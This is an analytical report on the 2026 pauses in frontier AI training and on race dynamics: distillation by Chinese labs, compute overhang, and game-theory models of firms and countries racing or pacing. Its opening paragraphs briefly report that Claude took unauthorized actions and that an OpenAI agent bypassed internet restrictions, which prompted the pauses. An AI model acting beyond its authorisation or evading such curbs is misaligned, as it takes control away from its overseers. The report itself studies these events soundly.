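Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, paused some of its own training that summer, at nearly the same time as OpenAI's pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave pretraining researchers safeguard work, and stopped developing new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before they could return to their old jobs. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry attribute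 both pauses to an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees. When two leading developers slow down together, the gap between them can stay the same while both lose time, so comparing them shows little about how much either pause delayed its developer.

In September OpenAI went much further. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a halt, with no fixed length, to all other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. Then on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

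Rivals quickly filled the gap in the market. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Sol on the market, which it had released on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

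Even if OpenAI had not paused, a new model from Google or Anthropic would probably have taken first place from it on some index. The top score on Epoch's index had been changing hands about every seven weeks for over two years, mostly without anyone pausing, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon almost exactly seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

It's also unclear whether these rivals released anything as capable as the model OpenAI withheld. They overtook its public models, but no outsider can compare Gemini 4 Neon with a shelved model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was well ahead of everything its rivals released that autumn, shelving it delayed the public's access to that level of capability. If it was about level with them, shelving it delayed almost nothing except OpenAI's own product.

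### Anthropic puts off its next model

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November comes closest to the case that matters, a developer putting off work on its next generation of AI. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model gets its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if the security and alignment work was not good enough by January.

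Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. If Anthropic keeps finishing a model every five or six weeks, as it seems to have done between July and October, its newest model will be unavailable for that research about a third of the time. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, which reduces the loss.

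Customers kept the current models during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller research projects were still running inside the company, and that they would make up for some of the delay but far from all of it. Starting six weeks late could therefore delay the finish by less than six weeks, if the researchers arrive in January with better methods. The transfer of staff adds to the delay, and might end up adding more time than the late start.

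Google's and Moonshot's releases in November don't show how far this pause set Anthropic back, because models take months to train and test, and those companies would have released the same ones if Anthropic had started on time. A model that begins pretraining in January probably won't reach the public until well into 2027, and no one could tell before then whether Anthropic has fallen behind.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors had also known about the delay for a month, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new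 model and listed it among the risks to the business.

Some people doubt that the pause was a choice. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". Tech Trenches is nearly as hostile but thinks Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how firm the November date was, since no outsider saw the original plan and none will see training begin. If a shortage of chips or an unfinished design would have pushed the start to December anyway, the voluntary part of the delay was much shorter than six weeks.

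### How much weight the pauses can bear

None of these pauses had a control group. To measure how much a pause delayed a company, one would need to know when it would have finished otherwise, and only people who work there have a good idea of that. Anthropic's summer pause shows why looking only at what happened next can be misleading. METR found the doubled pace of progress while its staff were inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4 during those months. AI was probably speeding up the research so much that the loss of a few weeks on part of it didn't stand out, so this is weak evidence that pausing some training causes no delay or even helps.

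Outside evaluators could in principle do better. A company could show them its training schedule before announcing a pause, and they could later check what had changed. METR's work shows that such access is possible, but also that little of what evaluators see may reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that the evaluators have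 received less, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The pauses show that a frontier company can stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race. OpenAI paused in August and released its strongest model in September, and Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and was still at or near the front in November. The pauses also show that one company stopping does not stop the others from releasing models, but supporters and opponents of pausing mostly agreed on that already. They disagree about how much a longer stop would delay the technology.

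A pause by the leading developer delays the technology by no more than its lead over the next developer. If a leader that is three months ahead loses six weeks, the technology arrives six weeks later and the leader still gets there first. If it loses a year, the technology arrives only three months later and the leader has probably lost its place. A company considering a short pause therefore can't assume that its rivals will cancel out the effect, and a leader that has kept its place through a few short pauses could still lose it in a long one.

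Six weeks is also too short for rivals to change much about how they work. They already have their chips, staff and plans for the next model, and they can still learn from the leader's latest release. After a year without new models from the leader, some might find they had relied on it more than they knew.

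## How much do the other projects depend on the leader?

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". That is right if those projects would keep their speed without a leader, but they might not. Followers train on the leader's outputs and raise money partly because of what the leader has shown to be possible, so losing the leader could slow them down. If the leader stopped, they might also pick up its staff and chips, which could speed them up. These effects can change a rival's arrival date even if the rival never decides to react.

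### Learning from whoever is ahead

The most direct way to learn from a leader is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the US Senate as prompting one model to generate outputs that can be used to train another. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges of this kind. By September, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic had found that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

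Distillation saves a follower much of the most expensive part of the work. American companies now use over half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, which rely on trial and error. A follower can train on the successful attempts without repeating most of the trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

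Followers also learn from the leader's example. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 followed about two months later. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, recalls that outsiders expected o1 to depend on an elaborate technique. R1 suggested that fairly plain reinforcement learning was enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes an older case involving AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information.

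A follower can save money by waiting. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, compared Chinese companies to cyclists riding in another cyclist's slipstream. Leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell much more cheaply a few months later. If two otherwise identical labs buy the same data, but one waits and pays a tenth of the price, that lab gets the same training result and has money left over.

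So if the leader slows down, its followers should too. But leaders also learn from followers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Epoch AI thinks ideas and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions often enough that copying methods does little to help followers catch up. It thinks copying a model's outputs matters more.

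### Turning chips into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the top American labs' lead over the Chinese labs from about 13 months to about 6.5. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. That should put them about 13 months ahead without distillation, judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. The estimate of 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measures, though that gap has ranged from four months to 14.

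The first step relies on a regular relationship between computing power and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits it like this:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is a constant, and b rises over time as methods improve. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of capability. A 16-fold increase is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months then equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

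Because of the same logarithmic relationship, some slowdowns would reduce the lead less than one might expect. If the American labs gave up half their computing power, the lead due to chips would fall from 13 months to 9.75. The actual lead after distillation would drop to just over three months if distillation always recovers 6.5 months, or to nearly five if it always recovers half the gap. IFP's figures are consistent with both. Labs also need chips for the experiments that improve their methods, so a lasting cut would probably keep shrinking the lead.

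ChinaTalk adds IFP's 6.5 months to the measured gap and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. It suspects that both numbers are too low. The measured gap might be two months too short because American companies keep finished models private for longer, and IFP's estimate covers only distillation, which is just one way to follow American work. With both adjustments, the total would be more than 15 months.

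### What happens if the leader holds a model back?

ChinaTalk uses these figures to argue that American companies could release models later without helping China much. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2028. A Chinese rival could match it seven months after its release by copying it, or 13 months after it was finished without copying it.

| American release | Chinese rival matches it | Gap between public models | Gap since the American model was finished |
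|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | August 2028 | 7 months | 7 months |
| July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months | 13 months |
| January 2029 | February 2029 | 1 month | 13 months |

A six-month hold leaves the public gap unchanged, because the rival gets its material six months late, but the true gap grows. With a longer hold, the public gap starts to shrink, because by then the rival can make progress without that material.

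All this applies when the leader releases a model late, as with Mythos. If the leader stopped its research instead, Chinese companies could keep copying the models already on sale until they caught up, and then they would have nothing left to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly on the grounds that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude.

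If the leader stops, the important number is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present position. The measured gap of seven months isn't quite that number because, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, such figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the laggard has now. On IFP's figures, catching up would take between seven months and a little over 13, depending on how long the leader's old models remain useful to copy.

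In the earlier result, which assumed fixed schedules, the technology arrived seven months later when every leading American company lost a year. If the first Chinese developer depended on American models right up to the end, the delay would be the full 12 months.

Chinese companies would lose much less if only one American company stopped than if all of them did. A Chinese company that can't get a new Claude can query a new GPT or Gemini instead. IFP's figure of 6.5 months covers what Chinese companies gain from all the American companies together, so a single company can't assume its own pause would delay them that long unless it is well ahead of every other company worth copying.

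### How solid are the six and a half months?

The evidence behind these estimates is thin. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI found that the pretraining compute saved in this kind of experiment depended heavily on the test, from several times on a science test to several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. It calls the evidence "patchy" and tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less. At 3.25 months per doubling, a threefold difference would be about five months and a tenfold difference about 11. IFP's estimate is well within that range, but quite different estimates would be too.

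The 13 months could be wrong too. The AI Futures Project has assumed that America has about five times as much computing power, and notes that both countries' chips are spread over many companies and uses. By IFP's conversion, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about seven and a half months. That would explain the whole measured gap and leave nothing for distillation to have recovered. The ratio of 16 seems the better comparison because it concerns AI labs, but the estimate of how much distillation recovered deserves some caution, since it depends so heavily on which ratio is used.

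Several writers doubt that copying explains so much. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation helps developers catch up faster, but finds the impact of the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed "very mixed". However, ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes an advisory from three US agencies saying that distillers have "significantly shorter" development times. American agencies and companies have reasons to play up the importance of copying, and Chinese companies have reasons to deny it.

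Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much larger estimate. It describes a Chinese strategy of following closely, using smuggled chips and stolen advances, to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. A pause by American AI companies wouldn't by itself stop the smuggling, so China would lose only part of that three-year benefit.

American companies may already be closing off distillation too. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, though it expects them to find workarounds.

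How much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model on the outputs of three commercial ones. When trained on questions and answers alone, it scored 3% on school-level word problems. With the reasoning included, it scored 52 to 55%. On a harder mathematics test, adding the reasoning only raised the score from 11% to between 12 and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version. In coding, a developer who uses Claude can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, so a distiller can copy those actions without seeing any reasoning. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have copied most in coding, which is also the ability that recursive self-improvement most needs.

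If the defences work, the Chinese companies fall further behind, but they also have less help to lose when the Americans pause. A seven-month American lead, with the Chinese companies receiving help worth 6.5 months, becomes a lead of about 13 months with no help. If the Americans jointly pause for a year, the two cases have nearly the same result.

The next few months could provide better evidence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, is late. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect the same month, which makes it harder to tell how much the loss of distillation contributed to the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of chips to affect the large training runs behind flagship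 models. If the smaller updates slow down well before the flagships do, that would suggest distillation mattered a lot.

### Where would the leader's staff and chips go?

When a company stops, its rivals may get the resources it was using, which speeds them up. 80,000 Hours observes that Amazon can't meet the demand for computing power, so when a chip doesn't go to China, another customer buys it, usually an American one. The same would happen to chips that a paused American company gave up. Chips do sometimes go unused. Asian data centres had spare capacity after the US tightened its rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But the law kept out the customers who wanted those chips, whereas American companies can legally buy chips from each other.

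IFP's conversion gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two companies have equal computing power, and one stops and lends half its chips to the other. The second company then has 1.5 times as much computing power as before, which gains it about 1.9 months. If it borrowed all the first company's chips, it would gain 3.25 months. It would have to keep them long enough to train and test new models, so a short loan would help less.

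Researchers who leave for a rival might be worth more to it than chips, because they bring the leader's ideas with them. Someone who joined a company to build the world's most capable model may not want to spend a year on something else. Customers can also leave, and their money can pay for a rival's next model. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue if they slow down together, but doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese labs. Switching between American companies is easier, since a business that leaves one can subscribe to another the same day.

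A rival gains more if the leader closes than if it pauses. Anthropic's pauses in 2026 freed very little for rivals, since its engineers stayed on the payroll and its existing models stayed on sale. If a company dissolved itself out of concern about AI risk, nearly everything it had would become available, and the most likely bidders would be the companies closest behind it.

### How much of a stop is lost time?

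Suppose the leader is 24 months of normal progress away from transformative AI and stops its large training runs for 12 months. During that year it keeps installing chips and testing ideas in small experiments, which together produce six months of normal progress. It then has 18 months of progress left, so it finishes in month 30, six months later than it would have without the stop.

time lost = length of the stop × (1 − share of progress that continues)

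The accumulated chips and ideas are called an overhang. A ban on large training runs stops a developer from using more compute in one model, but the available compute can still grow, and b in the capability formula can still rise as people think of better methods. Developers can then use both the extra compute and the better methods in the first large model after the ban, so progress may come in a bigger jump than people are used to.

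The figure of one half is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that most of AI companies' spending on computing goes to experiments, and that some innovations bring larger gains at larger scale, so researchers working only with small models might misjudge or miss them. If a quarter of progress continued, the stop would delay progress by nine months. If the stop also covered experiments, and investors cancelled their orders for chips, the delay would be nearly the full 12 months.

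An overhang lets the leader recover some of the time it loses by stopping, which can keep it in first place if its lead is long enough. A leader nine months ahead that stops for a year would lose first place if it lost all 12 months. If half its progress continues during the stop, it loses only six months and still finishes first. But any chips a rival buys during the stop speed up the rival and aren't available to the leader when it resumes.

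### Did ChatGPT bring transformative AI closer?

A striking new model also draws money and people into the field. AI Under Heaven reports, citing a source familiar with the situation, that DeepSeek might now be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. At the time the company was looking for something important to do, and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. If this single anonymous account is accurate, an American product helped create one of America's main competitors.

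In 2023, people worried about AI risk argued over whether some of their colleagues were responsible for this kind of acceleration. Safety-minded researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. Critics said RLHF had turned an awkward research tool into a product anyone could use, and that the product had set off an investment boom.

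One critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. A defender of RLHF research was willing to accept that figure if total AI investment was $200 to 500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5%. The critic thought this money mattered three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse by pushing both Microsoft and Google into it. Overall, he guessed that ChatGPT had brought the technology forward by 8 to 16 weeks. The defender's guess was lower, but not enormously so.

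IFP's later conversion can be used as a crude check. If 5% more money buys 5% more computing power, it is worth about a week. Counting the money five times gives 25% more, or about a month. So at least half of the critic's estimate has to come from the effect on the race, which is the hardest part to measure. RLHF's own share would be even smaller, because the method was simple enough that someone would probably have used it to build a popular product before long.

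A related dispute concerned Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company at the frontier. One critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer over about nine months. He argued that only Anthropic's public products came close to OpenAI's, since Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, he said, OpenAI could have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later and waited longer before adding to them.

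The reply was that releasing a product some months earlier is very different from reaching transformative AI some months earlier. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

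The critic answered that the effects compound. An early release brings early investment, which brings more chips and researchers, and eventually AI that speeds up AI research, so the months saved on the product are only a lower limit on the total time saved. His opponent doubted this, because if all of those things were going to happen anyway and each happened three months sooner, the end result should come at most three months sooner.

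The answer depends largely on what investors respond to. If a famous product prompts them to invest, and money and talent then arrive as fast as people can organise them, delaying the product by three months delays the money and talent by three months. If investors respond to how capable the models are, the timing of a single product hardly matters, because the next model will impress them anyway. Anthropic's defender guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. The story about DeepSeek fits the first view better, at least for the time when few people had noticed language models.

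That moment has passed. The same defender said he had been much more worried about this sort of acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, than he was a year later. If one company paused today, the field would lose one or two impressive releases, but its rivals would keep producing their own, so the effect on investment would probably be small. The effect would be larger if all the leading companies paused together.

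### Adding the effects together

With these effects included, the field's delay depends on how far the leader's date moves and how far its closest rival's date moves:

leader's net slip = length of the stop − time won back through overhang

rival's net slip = help lost + investment lost − inputs gained

field's delay = the leader's net slip, or the lead plus the rival's net slip, whichever is shorter

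The two cases below start from the same lead and the same stop. The numbers are invented, in months.

| | Rival copies the leader heavily | Rival takes on its staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 3 | 3 |
| Length of the stop | 12 | 12 |
| Time won back through overhang | 3 | 3 |
| Leader's net slip | 9 | 9 |
| Help the rival loses | 4 | 1 |
| Investment the rival loses | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs the rival gains | 1 | 2 |
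| Rival's net slip | 4 | −1 |
| **Field's delay** | **7** | **2** |

If the schedules were fixed, the delay would equal the three-month lead in both cases. Here it is more than twice the lead in the first case and less than the lead in the second. The delay could even be negative. If a company one month ahead closed down, and its staff and chips brought the second company's date forward by two months, the world would get transformative AI a month earlier than if the first company had carried on.

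If one American company pauses among several near-equals, it is reasonable to expect a lead of about three months. Its rivals can learn from one another, and a company that plans to resume will try to keep its people and chips. Assuming that the other projects' schedules are fixed therefore does little harm in this case.

If all the leading American companies stopped for a year, their Chinese rivals would lose most of what they had been copying. On IFP's figures, the Chinese companies might then reach transformative AI 13 months after the Americans' original date instead of seven. If overhang let the Americans make up half the lost year, they would be only six months late and would still finish first. If they made up none of it, they would be 12 months late and perhaps a month ahead, but these estimates are too rough to show who would win by so small a margin.

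## When one developer slows, do its rivals slow down or speed up?

So far, this report has assumed that a leader's pause changes its rivals' arrival dates only by giving them less to copy or by freeing staff and chips for them. But rivals that see the leader slow down can also decide how to respond. They can slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to overtake it.

Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B and slows down. B gains 100 points if it is first and loses some number of points if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

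B's payoff = chance of being first × 100 − chance of disaster × cost of disaster

| What B does once A has slowed | Chance B is first | Chance of disaster | Payoff if disaster costs 100 | If it costs 200 | If it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 20% | 5% | 15 | 10 | **0** |
| Carries on | 45% | 15% | 30 | **15** | −15 |
| Sprints | 60% | 25% | **35** | 10 | −40 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows that all three responses can be rational. If a disaster would be only as bad for B as winning would be good, B should speed up, because it could catch a slower A. If a disaster would be four times as bad, B should slow down.

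Now suppose A had never slowed. B's chance of being first would be 5% if it slowed, 20% if it carried on and 25% if it sprinted. The chance of disaster would be 15% even if B slowed, since A's work would still be dangerous, and 25% if B sprinted. B would then do best to carry on, whichever of the three costs applied. So A can't tell from seeing B carry on whether B would slow or sprint if A slowed.

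### How far would two firms go?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it rises or stays the same as that technology improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

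Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 20% for good, with a 5% chance of disaster. The firm would be adding a fifth to everything it expects to earn and risking a twentieth of it, so it should continue. The rule is:

continue while the proportional gain in profit > the disaster rate

Neither the size of the firm's profits nor its patience matters here, because both sides of the comparison are shares of the same future earnings.

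The two firms will stop somewhere between a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is the point at which a firm tied with its rival would gain too little from further progress to justify the risk. Once both firms reach the upper bound, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, because going on alone isn't worth the danger either. If one firm stops earlier, the other may continue for a while, but never past the upper bound.

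In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the prize grows by about 30% a year as a firm's technology improves, and the disaster rate starts at 20% a year and rises quickly. If the firms always split the market evenly, both stop after about a year, with a 22% chance that disaster has already struck. If market share depends on who is ahead, the frontier advances for 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is 44% to 78%. So two rational firms that see each other perfectly will stop, but they may stop very late. Each counts only its own lost profits and ignores everyone else's losses.

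### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If a firm stops and its rival learns of this only after a delay, the rival carries on in the meantime, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger keeps growing. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, meaning that neither would gain by changing its plan alone. There are also equilibria in which both stop. If the delay is shorter, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they go somewhat past the upper bound. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

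In the paper's illustrative case, racing forever becomes possible only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. This offers limited reassurance because the case assumes a disaster rate of 100% a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster within any given year. That much danger gives firms an unusually strong reason to stop.

Trust matters more. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

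- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms can stop together at once, but racing to disaster is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to stop first.
- Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out, so two rational firms are less and less likely to race forever as trust grows.

A shorter delay in learning that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together, until the delay becomes short enough. At 8% trust, the firms can stop together when the average delay is longer than about two years and four months. With a shorter delay, each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months and a firm loses less by stopping first.

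A rational rival can also behave like the crazy type if it thinks disaster is less likely. In the model, both firms know the disaster rate and agree on it. But if one thinks the rate is 30% a year and the other thinks it is 1%, the second may go on long after the first would have stopped. AI developers disagree at least this much about the danger, so the assumption that they agree is one of those that matter most.

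Another assumption is that stopping removes the danger, because the danger comes from building new systems rather than having them. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Stopping doesn't remove the risk already present, so a firm considers how much its next step would add. A severe risk can't stop the race if further steps don't raise it. A uniformly higher risk even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect.

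### If firms can slow down and start again

The developers that paused in 2026 all expected to resume, so the assumption that stopping is permanent doesn't describe them well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a standstill to full speed and change it at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than AI advances at full speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by slowing AI development enough for safeguards to keep up.

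Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, safety improves at half of full speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Their results then give three ranges:

| Disaster rate while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing |

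If safety improved at three-quarters of full speed, both boundaries would halve, to 2.5% and 5%. Faster safety research therefore makes it easier for rivals to slow down, because they give up less growth by staying level with safety.

In the middle range, one firm can't bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless earns 1.5% less than if it had raced too. If the two had started level, each would have earned 16% more if both had paced than if both had raced. The loss from a failed attempt is small here compared with the gain from success, though the balance could be quite different with other numbers.

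Even when pacing succeeds, the follower races until it has caught up, and then both firms pace. So a rival that keeps racing after the leader slows hasn't necessarily refused to cooperate, although the leader still has to give up its lead. If AI is already too far ahead of safety, the leader won't slow down at all, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

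Secret progress makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, four months after finishing it. A firm that secretly returned to full speed would gain a lead worth two months of full-speed progress before anyone could respond. Pacing can survive longer delays when racing is more dangerous. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, it survives delays of up to 4.7 years if the disaster rate is 7%, but only about five months if the rate is 5.2%. Anthropic held its first Mythos model for about four months, so delays of this size could matter if the danger is barely high enough to make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay.

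*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, a greater danger of catastrophe doesn't deter firms from racing, and it widens the paper's "suicide region", where firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to end up worse off. This can happen when the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone. A firm that waits still faces the danger from its rival and gives up the prize, as B would if it slowed while A kept racing. The paper also finds that verifying AI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable, so outside evaluators might not be enough.

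These models predict different results when danger rises because they make different assumptions about whether a firm can make itself safer by holding back. It can if a rival will copy the slowdown, but not if the rival will build the same thing a few weeks later. In the second case, being more afraid gives the firm no more reason to stop.

### Would two countries agree to stop?

Governments have more to lose than profits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that wins after pausing causes none. (Pausing here means taking more care and moving more slowly, so a country that pauses can still win.)

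Besides that 15%, the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control is measured in multiples of what a safe win is worth.
- Technological uncertainty makes the better-placed country less sure of winning.

The outcome can be one of four types. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each country wants to do what the other does, so both pausing and both racing are stable. In "Subversion" the leading country pauses, while the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake.

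Their formulas give these boundaries when the two countries are level:

| | Both race if losing control costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 safe wins | 8.9 safe wins |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two boundaries, the outcome depends on trust. Both boundaries are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, so countries would find it easier to pause if the loser could expect a share of the benefits.

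A lead gives the two countries different incentives to pause. Suppose the winner takes all, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries race or both pause. The leader will then pause, even if its rival keeps racing, once losing control is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower won't join a pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which is what opponents of a pause by one country fear.

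The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its main result follows fairly directly from letting the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning, since anyone would stop if the harm were large enough. Roussel and colleagues say the uncertainty in their model is about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one country always wins, so the uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict. Each country also chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the other does.

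Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These show growing concern, but a government can set up an institute without being willing to give up a race. Determining which of the four outcomes applies would require knowing what governments would give up, and on what terms.

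### What developers and governments have offered

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that it was "very hard" to reach a slowdown agreement enforceable on both sides. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

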